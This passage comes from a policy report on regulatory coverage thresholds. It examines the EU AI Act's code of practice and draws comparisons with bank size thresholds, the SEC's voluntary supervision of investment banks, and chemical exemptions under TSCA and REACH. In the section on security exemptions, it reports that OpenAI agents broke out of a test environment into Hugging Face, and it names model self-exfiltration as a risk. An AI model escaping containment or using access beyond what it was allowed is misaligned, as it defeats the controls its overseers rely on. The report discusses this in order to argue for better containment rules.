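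The one-third rule also leaves a gap for models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a start-up trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company modifies it using 2 × 10^24 more. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, enough for the modified model to be presumed to pose systemic risk. But the second company added only 22% of the original compute, so it isn't a provider by the usual test, and the start-up's own model was below 10^25. On a literal reading, nobody has systemic-risk duties for the modified model. The same could happen with any original model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

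A chain of companies could have a similar effect if each added 30% to the model it received. The Commission could still hold one of them responsible, because the test is whether the model changed significantly, and the one-third threshold is only an indication of that. It is harder for a company to judge significance in advance than to add up computing operations. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

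The rules deal with the Larch example, in which a parent company and its subsidiary split a training run. The guidelines treat later work by a provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model. The parent's share of the run alone is also nine times the European threshold.

### What the Act excuses open-weight developers from

Developers of open-weight models below the systemic-risk level are exempt from keeping technical documentation for regulators, writing documentation for companies that build on the model and, if they are based outside the EU, appointing a representative there. The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, nor does one that requires businesses with many users to buy a separate licence.

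The Commission reasons that open models help research and innovation, and that publishing a model's parameters, design and instructions already provides much of the transparency the paperwork is meant to provide. Published parameters don't show what the developer trained the model on, so the developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

The same reasoning explains why the exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk. Publishing a model's parameters doesn't show whether it can help someone make a weapon, and it makes a dangerous model harder to control. Training the largest version of Llama took nearly 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so open weights would not excuse Meta from any duty unless the Commission accepted that the model posed no systemic risk. The American framework, as sources described it, exempts open models regardless of capability.

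### Lighter duties for "similarly safe" models

The code reduces the work for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed. The developer picks a "safe reference model" that it knows well. This model must either have been on the market before the code was published or have passed a full assessment and been described in a report to the AI Office. The new model qualifies if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, and nothing else suggests that it is materially riskier.

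| Duty | Ordinary model with systemic risk | Similarly safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own risk assessment | Yes | Yes, reusing earlier work that still applies |
| Report to the AI Office | Yes | Yes, with reasons for the comparison |
| Tests by independent evaluators | Yes, if the developer can find qualified ones | No |
| New report every six months | Yes, for a developer's most capable models if they have changed | No |
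| Public summary | If needed to assess or reduce the risk | No |

This is a reasonable answer to the workload problem, because the hypothetical company with two new models and ten minor versions a year could save its outside evaluators for the new models. The company would also have to justify the label to a regulator, which OpenAI didn't have to do when it called GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model". But the public would learn no more than it did in OpenAI's case, because the company doesn't have to publish even a summary.

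Small increases can also add up, as they do when a company compares each model only with its previous release. The code lets developers disregard a "minor" increase that doesn't materially raise the risk, and a similarly safe model can become the reference for the next one. A long series of models could therefore go without outside tests. Comparing every model with the last one that outsiders tested would prevent this.

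A model that was on the market before July 2025 can also serve as the reference, even if nobody assessed it under the code. This matters less each year as new models surpass those of 2025.

### The exemption from security measures

The code's security measures, such as background checks and encrypted storage, protect a model's parameters from theft. A model is exempt from them if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The measures are expensive and would achieve little for such a model, since a thief could download a better one.

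A model's exemption depends on what other developers publish. By Raschka's estimate, open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones in December 2026. If that gap held, a closed model that led the field at its release would become exempt, and lose its protection under the code, about three months later. The open-weight model that triggers the exemption could come from a company that never signed the code.

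The word "inferior" is also ambiguous. Suppose a closed model scores 70 overall and 60 on biology, while the best open model scores 75 overall and 40 on biology. The closed model is weaker on average, but stealing it would be worthwhile for someone who wanted to make a biological weapon. The code says ambiguous wording should be read in light of the code's aim of reducing systemic risk, which favours keeping the protection. Comparing models on each dangerous capability separately would be clearer.

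The exemption also removes some measures in the security commitment that are unrelated to theft, such as isolating models so that they can't copy themselves out of the company's computers and checking training data for tampering. An open-weight competitor does not make either less useful. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment that failed to contain them, and a model can do that kind of damage without being the best available. The code's separate safety commitment still applies and may require similar containment, but it doesn't list specific measures for this.

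### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. TechInformed had counted more than 25 firms around August 2025, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Many of the 21 are small companies that probably have no model with systemic risk, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how much of the frontier the safety chapter covers.

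Mistral signed the code but had published no framework after the Seoul summit, according to METR's list. If one of its models poses systemic risk, the code requires Mistral to write a framework and show it to the AI Office. The company may not have to publish more than a summary.

Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said it supported AI safety but called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach (Legal60, *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*). The Commission says xAI must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

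No Chinese developer is on the list, not even the maker of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Choosing chapters when the law still applies

xAI's choice does little to weaken coverage of severe risks, because it signed the chapter that deals with them. Meta's refusal matters more, but the Act still requires it to evaluate any model with systemic risk, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. What Meta avoids is a promise to do these things in the way the code specifies. For example, the code calls for a first report within five days of learning that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. Unlike California's law, it does not require deaths or injuries. Meta could propose a different deadline and argue that it was adequate.

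Refusing to sign therefore saves a company much less than quitting a purely voluntary framework would. Suppose following the code costs €10 million a year, and a company thinks it could meet the Act's duties in its own way for €8 million. If answering the AI Office's extra questions would add €3 million, signing is €1 million cheaper. A company would refuse only if it expected larger savings or objected to something other than the cost, as Meta and xAI say they do.

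The AI Office also uses the code to assess companies that have not signed it. On 24 August 2026 it sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected developers to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed, still got further questions in November about their safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises those questions.

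Signing only some chapters is therefore a smaller threat to coverage than weak checking, which affects signatories and refusers alike. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups and others complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about compute and test results. Even an honest declaration may be inaccurate, because the guidelines allow a 30% error in compute estimates. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.17 × 10^25 and would have no reason to look for the difference.

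A developer can still avoid the Act by staying out of the European market. If the developer clearly forbids use of its model there, a company that builds the model into a European product becomes the responsible provider instead. That company may know almost nothing about how the model was trained or tested. If it can't get that information, it can realistically only use a different model or break the law.

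## Finance: voluntary supervision of investment banks and size thresholds for banks

Financial regulators have worked with coverage boundaries for much longer than AI policymakers, and the effects are easier to see. American banks report their size every quarter, so economists can count how many stay just below a threshold. The United States also supervised its largest investment banks through a voluntary programme from 2004 until the 2008 financial crisis.

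### Why business moves across a boundary

*The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (Goodhart, 2008) argued that an effective rule penalises the firms it covers relative to those just outside it, so business moves to the firms outside. *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (Brunnermeier, Crockett, Goodhart and colleagues, 2009) traced how money then moves in good times and in crises.

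In a hypothetical example, a bank and an unregulated fund each lend $100 at 5% interest and borrow most of it at 4%. The rules require the bank to put up $10 of its owners' money, while the fund puts up only $2. In a bad year, some borrowers default and each lender loses $6.

| | Bank | Unregulated fund |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' money | $10 | $2 |
| Borrowed money | $90 | $98 |
| Good year | Profit of $1.40, or 14% of the owners' money | Profit of $1.08, or 54% |
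| Bad year | Loss of $4.60, which the owners can absorb | Loss of $4.92, of which the fund's lenders bear $2.92 |

In good years the fund's owners earn almost four times as much on their money, so investors prefer the fund. The bank responds by setting up its own fund, as commercial banks did before 2007 with separate companies that held mortgage securities and other assets off the banks' books. In a bad year the fund's lenders move their money to the bank, which looks safer. The fund then has to sell its assets quickly, which lowers the price of similar assets held by others. The boundary therefore encourages lending outside it during a boom and makes the reversal in a crisis more severe.

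Britain went through this cycle in the early 1970s. "Fringe banks" outside the main controls financed much of the property market, and both collapsed in late 1973. The Bank of England organised a rescue of the sounder banks, and a 1979 law extended the regulatory boundary to all banks. But Brunnermeier and colleagues don't think every outflow is bad. When foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, a huge London office development, British regulators were relieved that their own banks had not.

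Regulating all financial firms alike, or none of them, would remove the boundary, but the group considers neither realistic. It advises supervisors to expect avoidance and suggests that a rule nobody tries to avoid may be ineffective. No avoidance of AI compute thresholds has been documented, possibly because they too are ineffective.

Work could also move from covered to uncovered developers in AI, but probably more slowly. Investors can move money in an afternoon, while an uncovered developer needs chips and skilled researchers before it can take over a covered developer's work. The reversal has no close equivalent in AI. Customers might abandon an uncovered developer after an accident, but people could still use any open-weight models it had already published.

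### Five investment banks under voluntary supervision

In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme. The SEC already regulated investment banks' broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that trade securities, but it had no general power over the parent companies or other subsidiaries. Five firms without another main regulator agreed to let the SEC supervise their whole group: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

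The investment banks had strong reasons to join the voluntary supervision programme, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC’s Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). Under a European directive, American securities groups faced significant restrictions on their European business unless they showed that a US regulator supervised the whole group. Members' broker-dealers could also use a more favourable method, based on their own mathematical models, to calculate how much capital they had to hold. Capital is the value of a firm's assets minus its debts, which is how much the firm can lose before it can't repay everyone.

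The table sets the main requirements beside what the auditors found at Bear Stearns, which joined in November 2005 and collapsed in March 2008.

| What members accepted | Bear Stearns |
|---|---|
| Capital of at least 10% of assets, weighted by risk | Above 10% throughout, on its own figures |
| Enough cash to last a year without unsecured borrowing | Met the requirement, but then lost its secured borrowing too |
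| A documented system for controlling risk | Too few risk managers, and late reviews of its mortgage models |
| SEC inspection of the whole group | SEC approved membership before finishing the inspection |
| Regular financial reports to the SEC | SEC watched its capital and cash daily from mid-2007 |

Bear Stearns had roughly $33 of assets for every dollar of capital, so a fall of about 3% in the value of its assets would have wiped the capital out. It still passed the 10% test because the weighting counts assets that look safe at only a fraction of their value. If $33 of assets counts as $9, one dollar of capital is 11% of the weighted assets.

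The cash test failed in a different way. It assumed that lenders might refuse unsecured loans for a year but would keep lending against good collateral, perhaps on worse terms. In the week of 10 March 2008, lenders refused secured loans too. Bear Stearns had raised its cash and similar reserves from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to $21 billion in early March, but within days it needed emergency funding from the US Federal Reserve and had to sell itself to JP Morgan.

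The other members had left the programme by the autumn. On 15 September Lehman Brothers announced it would file for bankruptcy, and Bank of America announced it was buying Merrill Lynch. Six days later the Federal Reserve approved applications from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to become bank holding companies, which put them under its compulsory supervision. The SEC announced on 26 September that it was ending the programme.

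### Did the programme fail because it was voluntary?

In the *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), SEC chairman Christopher Cox said the financial crisis had made it abundantly clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". Investment banks could withdraw from the SEC's supervision programme whenever they liked, and Cox believed this had weakened the supervisors' mandate. Programme staff similarly told auditors that a firm's right to leave created tension when staff wanted to impose tougher requirements.

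The auditors' evidence better supports the view that supervision was weak. SEC staff knew that Bear Stearns held more mortgage securities than its internal limits allowed, that it had borrowed heavily, and that its risk managers lacked expertise in mortgages. The staff made no effort to limit the mortgages or the borrowing. An outside expert hired by the SEC Office of Inspector General found no sign that staff had required Bear Stearns to raise more capital before March 2008, or even pressed it informally to do so. The staff acted as though they had no mandate to ask while its capital ratio stayed above 10%.

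That last finding fits both explanations. Supervisors who fear that a member will leave may well avoid confronting it. But they could have asked Bear Stearns for more capital to see whether it would refuse, and apparently they never did. Firms also had reasons to stay, because a firm that left would have lost the favourable capital method and needed another supervisor to meet European requirements.

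The SEC also failed at tasks for which it already had the firms' consent. Cox moved responsibility for inspections to a different division in March 2007, and 18 months later that division had not completed one. The whole programme had about 25 staff, fewer than the 38 people on the EU's new AI enforcement team. ProPublica's *Flawed SEC Program Failed to Rein in Investment Banks* reports that as late as July 2008, Cox told Congress that oversight efforts including the programme had "gone far" to adapt regulation to current needs. If he believed the scheme was unworkable because it was voluntary, he should have given a stronger warning by then.

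Compulsory supervision did not save other firms in the same crisis. Brunnermeier and colleagues write that highly regulated institutions were central to it. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had a regulator with legal powers over them, but the government still had to take them over in September 2008.

The SEC's supervision programme was voluntary, which seems to explain only some of the gaps in its membership. The auditors worried about several other large firms with many customers and unregulated subsidiaries. A few could have volunteered for group supervision but had not. Most were ineligible for the SEC's programme, so making it compulsory without changing its entry rules would still have left them out.

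This evidence does not show that better supervision would have saved Bear Stearns. The auditors did not try to establish why the bank collapsed, and the SEC division that ran the programme disputed much of their report, though it accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it. Still, the programme's weak requirements and timid supervision are better documented than any harm from the banks' right to leave it.

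An AI developer could also pass every test in its framework and then cause harm in a way the test designers had assumed would not happen. Whether or not membership is compulsory, a framework that relies on outside reviewers needs people with the time and authority to challenge a result. Inducements like the SEC's are less common in AI, where members mostly gain a better reputation or easier dealings with governments. The SEC's inducement is a bad model to copy, because letting members use a more favourable capital calculation weakened one safeguard in order to add another.

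### Banks that stop at $10 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American law passed after the financial crisis, made several duties depend on a bank's total assets. A bank with more than $10 billion comes under a new consumer protection regulator. A bank that stayed above $10 billion for four consecutive quarters also had to run yearly stress tests, which estimate its losses in a bad economy, until a 2018 law raised the threshold for this duty. The Act also limits what a bank above $10 billion can charge shops when customers pay by debit card. The cap is 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase, or 23 cents on a $40 purchase, which is about half the average fee before the cap.

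*Fear of $10 Billion* (Liberty Street Economics, 2016), by two researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares about five years before the Act with five years after it to see whether banks avoided the threshold.

| Measure | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports of $9–11 billion in assets that were below $10 billion | 48% | 77% |
| Quarterly reports just under $10 billion followed by a full year above it | 25 of 167 (15%) | 16 of 217 (7%) |

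They found no similar shift between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion. A general slowdown in bank growth is therefore an unlikely explanation, since it should have affected those ranges too. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, confirmed part of the mechanism by showing that banks just below a threshold increased their assets and loans more slowly.

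Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, used the bunching to estimate what the rules cost. They modeled what size banks would be without the thresholds, then calculated how high the cost must be to produce the observed cluster. A bank will give up only as much profit from growth as it saves by avoiding the rules, so a bigger cluster implies a higher cost. They estimated the cost at 0.41% of annual profits for the duties that began at $10 billion and another 0.11% for those that began at $50 billion. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, this came to about $4.2 million a year, enough to hire 52 compliance officers.

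Banks' own estimates were usually much higher. Alvero and colleagues suspect that banks exaggerate to win looser rules. That is plausible, but their own method could underestimate the cost, because a bank that finds it hard to stop growing may cross the threshold even though the rules are expensive. The two approaches therefore give a range. AI developers' estimates of a framework's cost deserve the same suspicion as the banks' estimates.

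As a check, Alvero and colleagues applied their method to the years before the Act and to round numbers with no legal significance, such as $20 billion, and found no cost in either case. The New York researchers had found no systematic evidence of bunching at $50 billion because so few banks were that large, but the later study did detect it. There are even fewer frontier AI developers than large banks, so a study of compute thresholds would also have few cases to examine.

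Bunching may be partly desirable in banking. The failure of a very large bank can damage the whole economy, and the New York researchers point out that rules which discourage size might reduce that danger, though not at $10 billion, because banks of that size are too small to pose it. Training compute, by contrast, is only a proxy for danger, so a model kept just below a compute threshold may not be any safer.

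### The higher threshold and Silicon Valley Bank

In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold for stricter supervision of large banks from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve kept the power to apply stricter rules to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion, so Davis Polk's *Final Tailoring Rules for U.S. Banking Organizations* (2019), a law firm memo, gives $100 billion as the new minimum. Supporters said the change would match the rules more closely to the risks. Opponents expected most of the benefit to go to the banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* (2019).

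The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring* (2026) found that when the threshold moved, banks began to cluster below the new one. Between 2016 and 2019, about three-quarters of quarterly reports from banks with $40–60 billion in assets showed less than $50 billion. After the new rules took effect, that cluster shrank and a new one appeared just below $100 billion. A weaker cluster appeared below $250 billion, where fewer new duties begin. The rate at which banks grew past $50 billion roughly doubled.

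This is unusually good evidence that the banks were responding to the rules, because few other explanations would account for the cluster moving when the legal threshold did. It doesn't show that the thresholds stop growth altogether. Five banks passed $100 billion under the new rules, compared with four in the earlier period, and four passed $250 billion, compared with two. Those numbers are too small for a conclusion about growth, especially since pandemic aid and inflation also made banks larger.

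Silicon Valley Bank grew from about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. In March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day, and the bank failed. Before 2018, a bank that size would have been far above the main threshold.

Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision. It blamed the bank's managers and board for failing to manage its risks, and the Fed's supervisors for underestimating the bank's weaknesses and doing too little about those they found. It also blamed the looser rules, and concluded that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient (quoted in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key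 roles in failure of SVB*, 2023).

Critics used that concession against the review's emphasis on the 2018 law. The American Bankers Association's *ABA Banking Journal* reported both the concession and the complaint by Michael Barr, who led the review, that the looser rules had impeded supervision. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* put more weight on inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate rises. The Federal Reserve's inspector general also investigated. According to Davis Polk's *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023), the inspector general was harsher on the supervisory staff and blamed the new categories for lighter supervision only for the period when the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

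The exception matters because the 2018 law had removed the stricter standards from banks of exactly that size, and Silicon Valley Bank was growing quickly at the time. But the stress tests it did not have to take might not have exposed its main problem, because the Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 assumed very low interest rates and the bank's losses came from rising ones. The higher threshold probably left the bank weaker and less closely watched than it would have been. The case that the old threshold would have saved it is much weaker, because supervisors did little about the problems they had already found.

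Thresholds that wait for a stable measurement work poorly when growth is fast. The old $10 billion threshold for bank stress tests had a four-quarter rule, which made sense because it stopped banks from moving in and out of the requirements with every small change in assets. An AI model can become obsolete within four quarters of its release, so AI frameworks can't copy the delay.

Regulators have continued to revise the rules, proposing changes to requirements for the very largest banks in June 2025 and to the wider capital framework in March 2026, according to the Cleveland Fed. In May 2026 the International Center for Law & Economics argued that poorly chosen size thresholds can take the place of reasoning about actual risk. The defence of size thresholds is that they are objective and transparent and leave little room for arbitrage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Over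 the Line*. Although banks find it hard to disguise their total assets, the bunching studies suggest they can still stay below a threshold by growing more slowly.

### Risky loans that moved outside the banks

Bunching studies show which firms stay below a threshold, but not who takes over the business that covered firms give up. Some evidence on this comes from a study of leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already have a lot of debt, often to pay for a takeover. In March 2013 three American bank regulators issued guidance telling banks to be more careful with these loans, especially when a company would owe more than six times its yearly earnings. Banks that ignored the guidance risked trouble with their supervisors, even though it was not a binding law.

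*Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2017) found that the largest and most closely supervised banks cut this lending most, and only after the regulators clarified the guidance in November 2014. Nonbank lenders took up much of the business. They also borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund the new loans. The study did not find that they lent more carelessly than banks had.

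This interpretation is uncertain because the study could not trace each borrowed dollar to a particular loan. If it is right, the banks still faced some of the risk, but less than before. Suppose a bank stops making $100 million loans and instead lends $70 million to a fund that makes one. The company defaults, and the fund recovers $60 million. The bank loses $10 million, compared with $40 million if it had made the loan itself. But its supervisors now have to examine the fund's loans to see what the bank is exposed to.

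In December 2025 two of the three regulators withdrew the guidance, saying among other things that it had pushed this lending outside the regulated sector.

Banks changed their behaviour once they knew what their supervisors meant, which is relevant to AI frameworks that leave terms such as "significantly more capable" undefined. Similar financing could also arise in AI, where a company that follows a strict framework for its own models might invest in a less careful developer or rent it the chips to train a model. A framework could ask members to disclose large deals of this kind. These deals would be difficult to detect from outside because most cloud computing contracts are private, whereas banks report their lending to supervisors in detail.

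### Remedies that finance has tried

One remedy is to name individual firms instead of waiting for them to cross a general threshold. Brunnermeier and colleagues proposed that supervisors identify the firms whose failure would disrupt an important market and let each choose between shrinking and accepting regulation. The criteria would be public, and a firm could appeal. They expected most firms to shrink and considered this a success, because a small fund can fail without a rescue.

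The Dodd-Frank Act gave a council of American regulators a similar power over firms that are not banks. The council designated the insurers AIG, MetLife and Prudential Financial, and the lender GE Capital. It released GE Capital in 2016, after the company had sold most of its business. MetLife won a court challenge the same year, partly because the council had not considered what designation would cost the company. By late 2018 the council had released the other two. Designation covered firms that a test for banks would have missed, but it took years of work for each firm.

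The EU's power to designate AI models below its compute threshold works in much the same way. A purely voluntary framework can designate its members' models but can't bind developers that haven't joined. The option to shrink is also less useful for AI, because a smaller model may be just as dangerous, whereas a smaller fund does less damage when it fails.

Regulators can instead write rules for an activity, whoever carries it out. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggested limiting how much anyone could borrow against a home, and varying the limit with the state of the housing market. Borrowers could get round the limit by taking a second mortgage or using a lender abroad. To deter this, the law could let lenders recover a mortgage debt only if it was a first mortgage from a bank established in the country. A lender that helped a borrower avoid the limit might then never get its money back, so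 inspectors would not have to find every hidden loan for the rule to work.

The activity approach suits some AI risks well. A rule that any test of hacking ability must run on an isolated, monitored system would have applied to OpenAI's July experiment regardless of the models' training compute or release plans. The mortgage rule's enforcement is harder to copy, because it relies on lenders needing courts to collect their debts, and a developer that runs an unsafe test needs nothing from the state afterwards. A voluntary framework would also apply only to members that carry out the activity.

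Regulators also use judgement near the threshold. The 2019 rules sort large banks by five indicators, including size, activity across borders and short-term funding from financial markets, according to the OCC (2019), one of the regulators that wrote them. A bank with $150 billion in assets can therefore face stricter rules than another of the same size. Silicon Valley Bank reached none of the levels that would have moved it into a stricter category, although about 94% of its deposits were above the insured limit, so depositors were likely to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble. The Federal Reserve could have applied stricter standards to banks of that size but had chosen lighter ones.

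An AI framework could likewise combine compute, capability tests and a model's permissions inside the company to set which models are covered, as long as the developer could not choose among these criteria. Discretion is riskier when a developer exercises it over its own models than in banking, where a bank has to persuade someone else.

Gradual increases in requirements would be easier for AI frameworks to copy. Banks bunch less at the $250 billion threshold, where they mostly face stricter versions of rules they already follow, which suggests that adding duties gradually reduces the incentive to stay below a threshold. An AI framework could require a quick automated check for most models, more tests above a first threshold and outside evaluators above a second. The improvement would be modest, because in the invented example for compute thresholds, halving the burden of crossing a threshold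 narrows the gap above it by only about 30%.

Brunnermeier and colleagues also recommend drawing the regulatory boundary where few customers would switch across it. For example, they would leave most hedge funds unregulated but require high minimum investments, so that ordinary savers could not use them in place of bank deposits. Customers of AI models can often change supplier by altering a few lines of code. If a framework covers only one of two similarly capable models, customers will therefore move to whichever is cheaper or less restricted.

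## Chemicals: exemptions for existing substances and the voluntary phase-out of PFOA

Banks stay below a size threshold by growing more slowly, and some of their lending moves to firms outside the rules. Chemical companies can stay outside the rules by continuing to sell an old chemical that the law exempts, or by replacing a restricted chemical with a similar one that no rule names yet.

### Old chemicals and new ones

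Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it made or imported a new chemical. Companies could keep selling the about 62,000 chemicals already in use without a review. The EPA could restrict an existing chemical if it proved that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk, but this was very hard to do. The agency banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, and two years later a federal court overturned most of the ban, partly because the EPA had not shown that a less burdensome remedy would fail.

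Until 2016 the EPA spent most of its effort under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) on new chemicals, according to *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*. *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety*, by the campaign group Toxic-Free Future, notes that even for these chemicals, companies did not have to supply a minimum set of safety data and could start production if the EPA took no action within 90 days.

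Even a light review can favour old chemicals. Suppose a company invents a solvent that is safer than the one it sells now and earns 10 cents more profit per kilogram. Preparing the notice, running some tests and answering the EPA's questions costs $200,000. If the company expects to sell the new solvent for five years, it must sell 400,000 kg a year to recover that cost. The old solvent is exempt, so it carries no such cost, however dangerous it is. In a small market, the exemption therefore leads the company to keep selling the more dangerous solvent.

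Congress exempted existing chemicals because the EPA could not have reviewed 62,000 of them at once and many factories depended on them. Europe also exempted about 100,000 chemicals that were on the market by September 1981, but required tests for new ones in volumes as low as 10 kg a year. The European Commission later cited the damage to innovation as one reason for replacing that system.

AI rules contain milder versions of this exemption. For example, the EU gave developers two extra years to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Such exemptions matter less for AI because customers usually stop using a model within a year or two, while a chemical can be sold for a century.

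### What the 2016 amendments changed

Congress rewrote the Act in 2016, partly because of long-standing concerns about the limits of the EPA's powers, according to Yen and Bowers's *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2021). The table draws on the EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) for new chemicals and on the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2025) for existing ones.

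| | 1976 law | Since 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| New chemicals | The company could start unless the EPA objected in time | The EPA must decide on the risk before the company starts |
| Existing chemicals | The EPA could review them | The EPA must select and review them |
| Costs | Counted in judging whether a risk was unreasonable | Count only in choosing the restriction |

If the EPA misses its deadline for a new chemical, the company usually gets its fee back but still can't start production. The agency often misses the deadline. Its backlog was 571 submissions on 1 June 2026, down from 584 in January, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026). At that pace, the EPA would take about 18 years to clear it.

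The reviews of old chemicals are slower still. The amendments required the EPA to have at least 20 high-priority chemicals under evaluation by the end of 2019. At 20 evaluations at a time and three years each, reviewing 1,000 chemicals would take 150 years. So the amendments immediately raised the barrier for every new chemical but only gradually reduced the advantage of old ones. An AI framework that required approval before release could also favor older models if it had too few reviewers, because every delay would keep customers on those models.

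### Exemptions for small quantities

A company that makes no more than 10,000 kg of a new chemical a year can apply for a low-volume exemption, according to Goldberg Segalla's *EPA Removes Toxic Substances Control Act Exemptions for PFAS*. The EPA's review is then supposed to take 30 days instead of 90.

Quantity is easy to measure but can be a poor guide to harm. Suppose one factory releases 9,000 kg a year of a chemical that never breaks down, and another releases 15,000 kg a year of one that lasts ten days on average. Only the first chemical's annual volume is small enough for the exemption. But after 30 years, 270,000 kg of it have built up in the environment, while the amount of the second never exceeds about 400 kg.

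PFAS, the best-known chemicals of this type, are a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals with very strong carbon-fluorine bonds, and many hardly break down in nature. Some PFAS received exemptions in the past, according to AIHA's *EPA Finalizes Process for Reviewing New Chemicals* (2024). The EPA began treating new PFAS as ineligible for exemptions in 2021, and its December 2024 rule made this binding. The rule also excludes certain other persistent, toxic chemicals that build up in living things, and it requires companies to wait for approval before using any low-volume exemption.

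The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, called the loss of the exemption an unnecessary hurdle for PFAS (Indian Chemical News, *ACC statement on TSCA new chemicals review final procedural rule*, 2024). The EPA estimated the whole rule's net cost to industry at about $203,000 a year. That estimate measures paperwork and fees better than the cost of products that companies decide not to launch.

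Europe's main chemicals regulation, REACH, took effect in 2007 and requires companies to register both old and new chemicals. It has several thresholds, so the data a company must supply depend on how much of a chemical it makes or imports.

| Tonnes a year | What the company must supply |
|---|---|
| Under 1 | No registration |
| 1–10 | Basic properties and a few simple toxicity tests |
| 10–100 | More toxicity tests and a chemical safety report |
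| 100–1,000 | Longer animal studies as well |
| Over 1,000 | The fullest set, including studies of reproduction |

As with the graduated rules for large banks, a company gains less by staying below any one of these thresholds. But REACH counts each legal entity's tonnage separately. A group that imports 27 tonnes through one subsidiary must supply the data for the 10–100 tonne band, but it can stay in the band below by splitting the imports equally among three subsidiaries. California's AI law prevents this kind of splitting for revenue by counting a company's affiliates together with it.

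REACH also exempts polymers, the very large molecules that make up plastics, from registration, although companies must usually register the smaller molecules used to make them. The reasoning is that most polymers are too large to enter living cells. That is often true of the finished plastic, but manufacturers may use or release other chemicals when making it. The United States has its own polymer exemption, and the EPA removed certain polymers containing PFAS from it in 2010.

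There is little published evidence of how companies behave near these thresholds. Regulators keep most companies' exact tonnages confidential, so economists can't count the companies just below 10 tonnes as they counted banks just below $10 billion. The European Commission had expected companies to register about 30,000 existing chemicals, but by the last deadline in 2018 they had registered about 21,500. Some companies may have cut their output to below a tonne or stopped selling a chemical. The Commission may also have overestimated how many chemicals were in use.

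The US may loosen its rules on reporting PFAS. A 2023 rule requires companies to report the PFAS they have made or imported since 2011. In November 2025 the EPA proposed to exempt PFAS that are made for research or make up 0.1% or less of a product, and asked whether to add a threshold for production volume, according to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. Under the 0.1% exemption, a company that sold 50,000 tonnes of a coating with 0.1% PFAS could leave 50 tonnes unreported. In April 2026 the EPA postponed the start of reporting and left the exemptions for a later rule, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Proposes to Scale Back TSCA PFAS Reporting Rule*.

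A Senate draft from February 2026 would write a modified low-volume exemption into the statute, according to Arnold & Porter's *The Chemical Compound* (2026). Depending on the wording, that could make it harder for the EPA to exclude dangerous chemicals from the exemption by changing its own rules.

### The voluntary phase-out of PFOA

Perfluorooctanoic acid, or PFOA, is a PFAS with a chain of eight carbon atoms. Manufacturers used it to make fluoropolymers, plastics that include the non-stick coating Teflon. By 2006, scientists had found PFOA in the blood of the general American population and linked it to developmental and other harm in laboratory animals.

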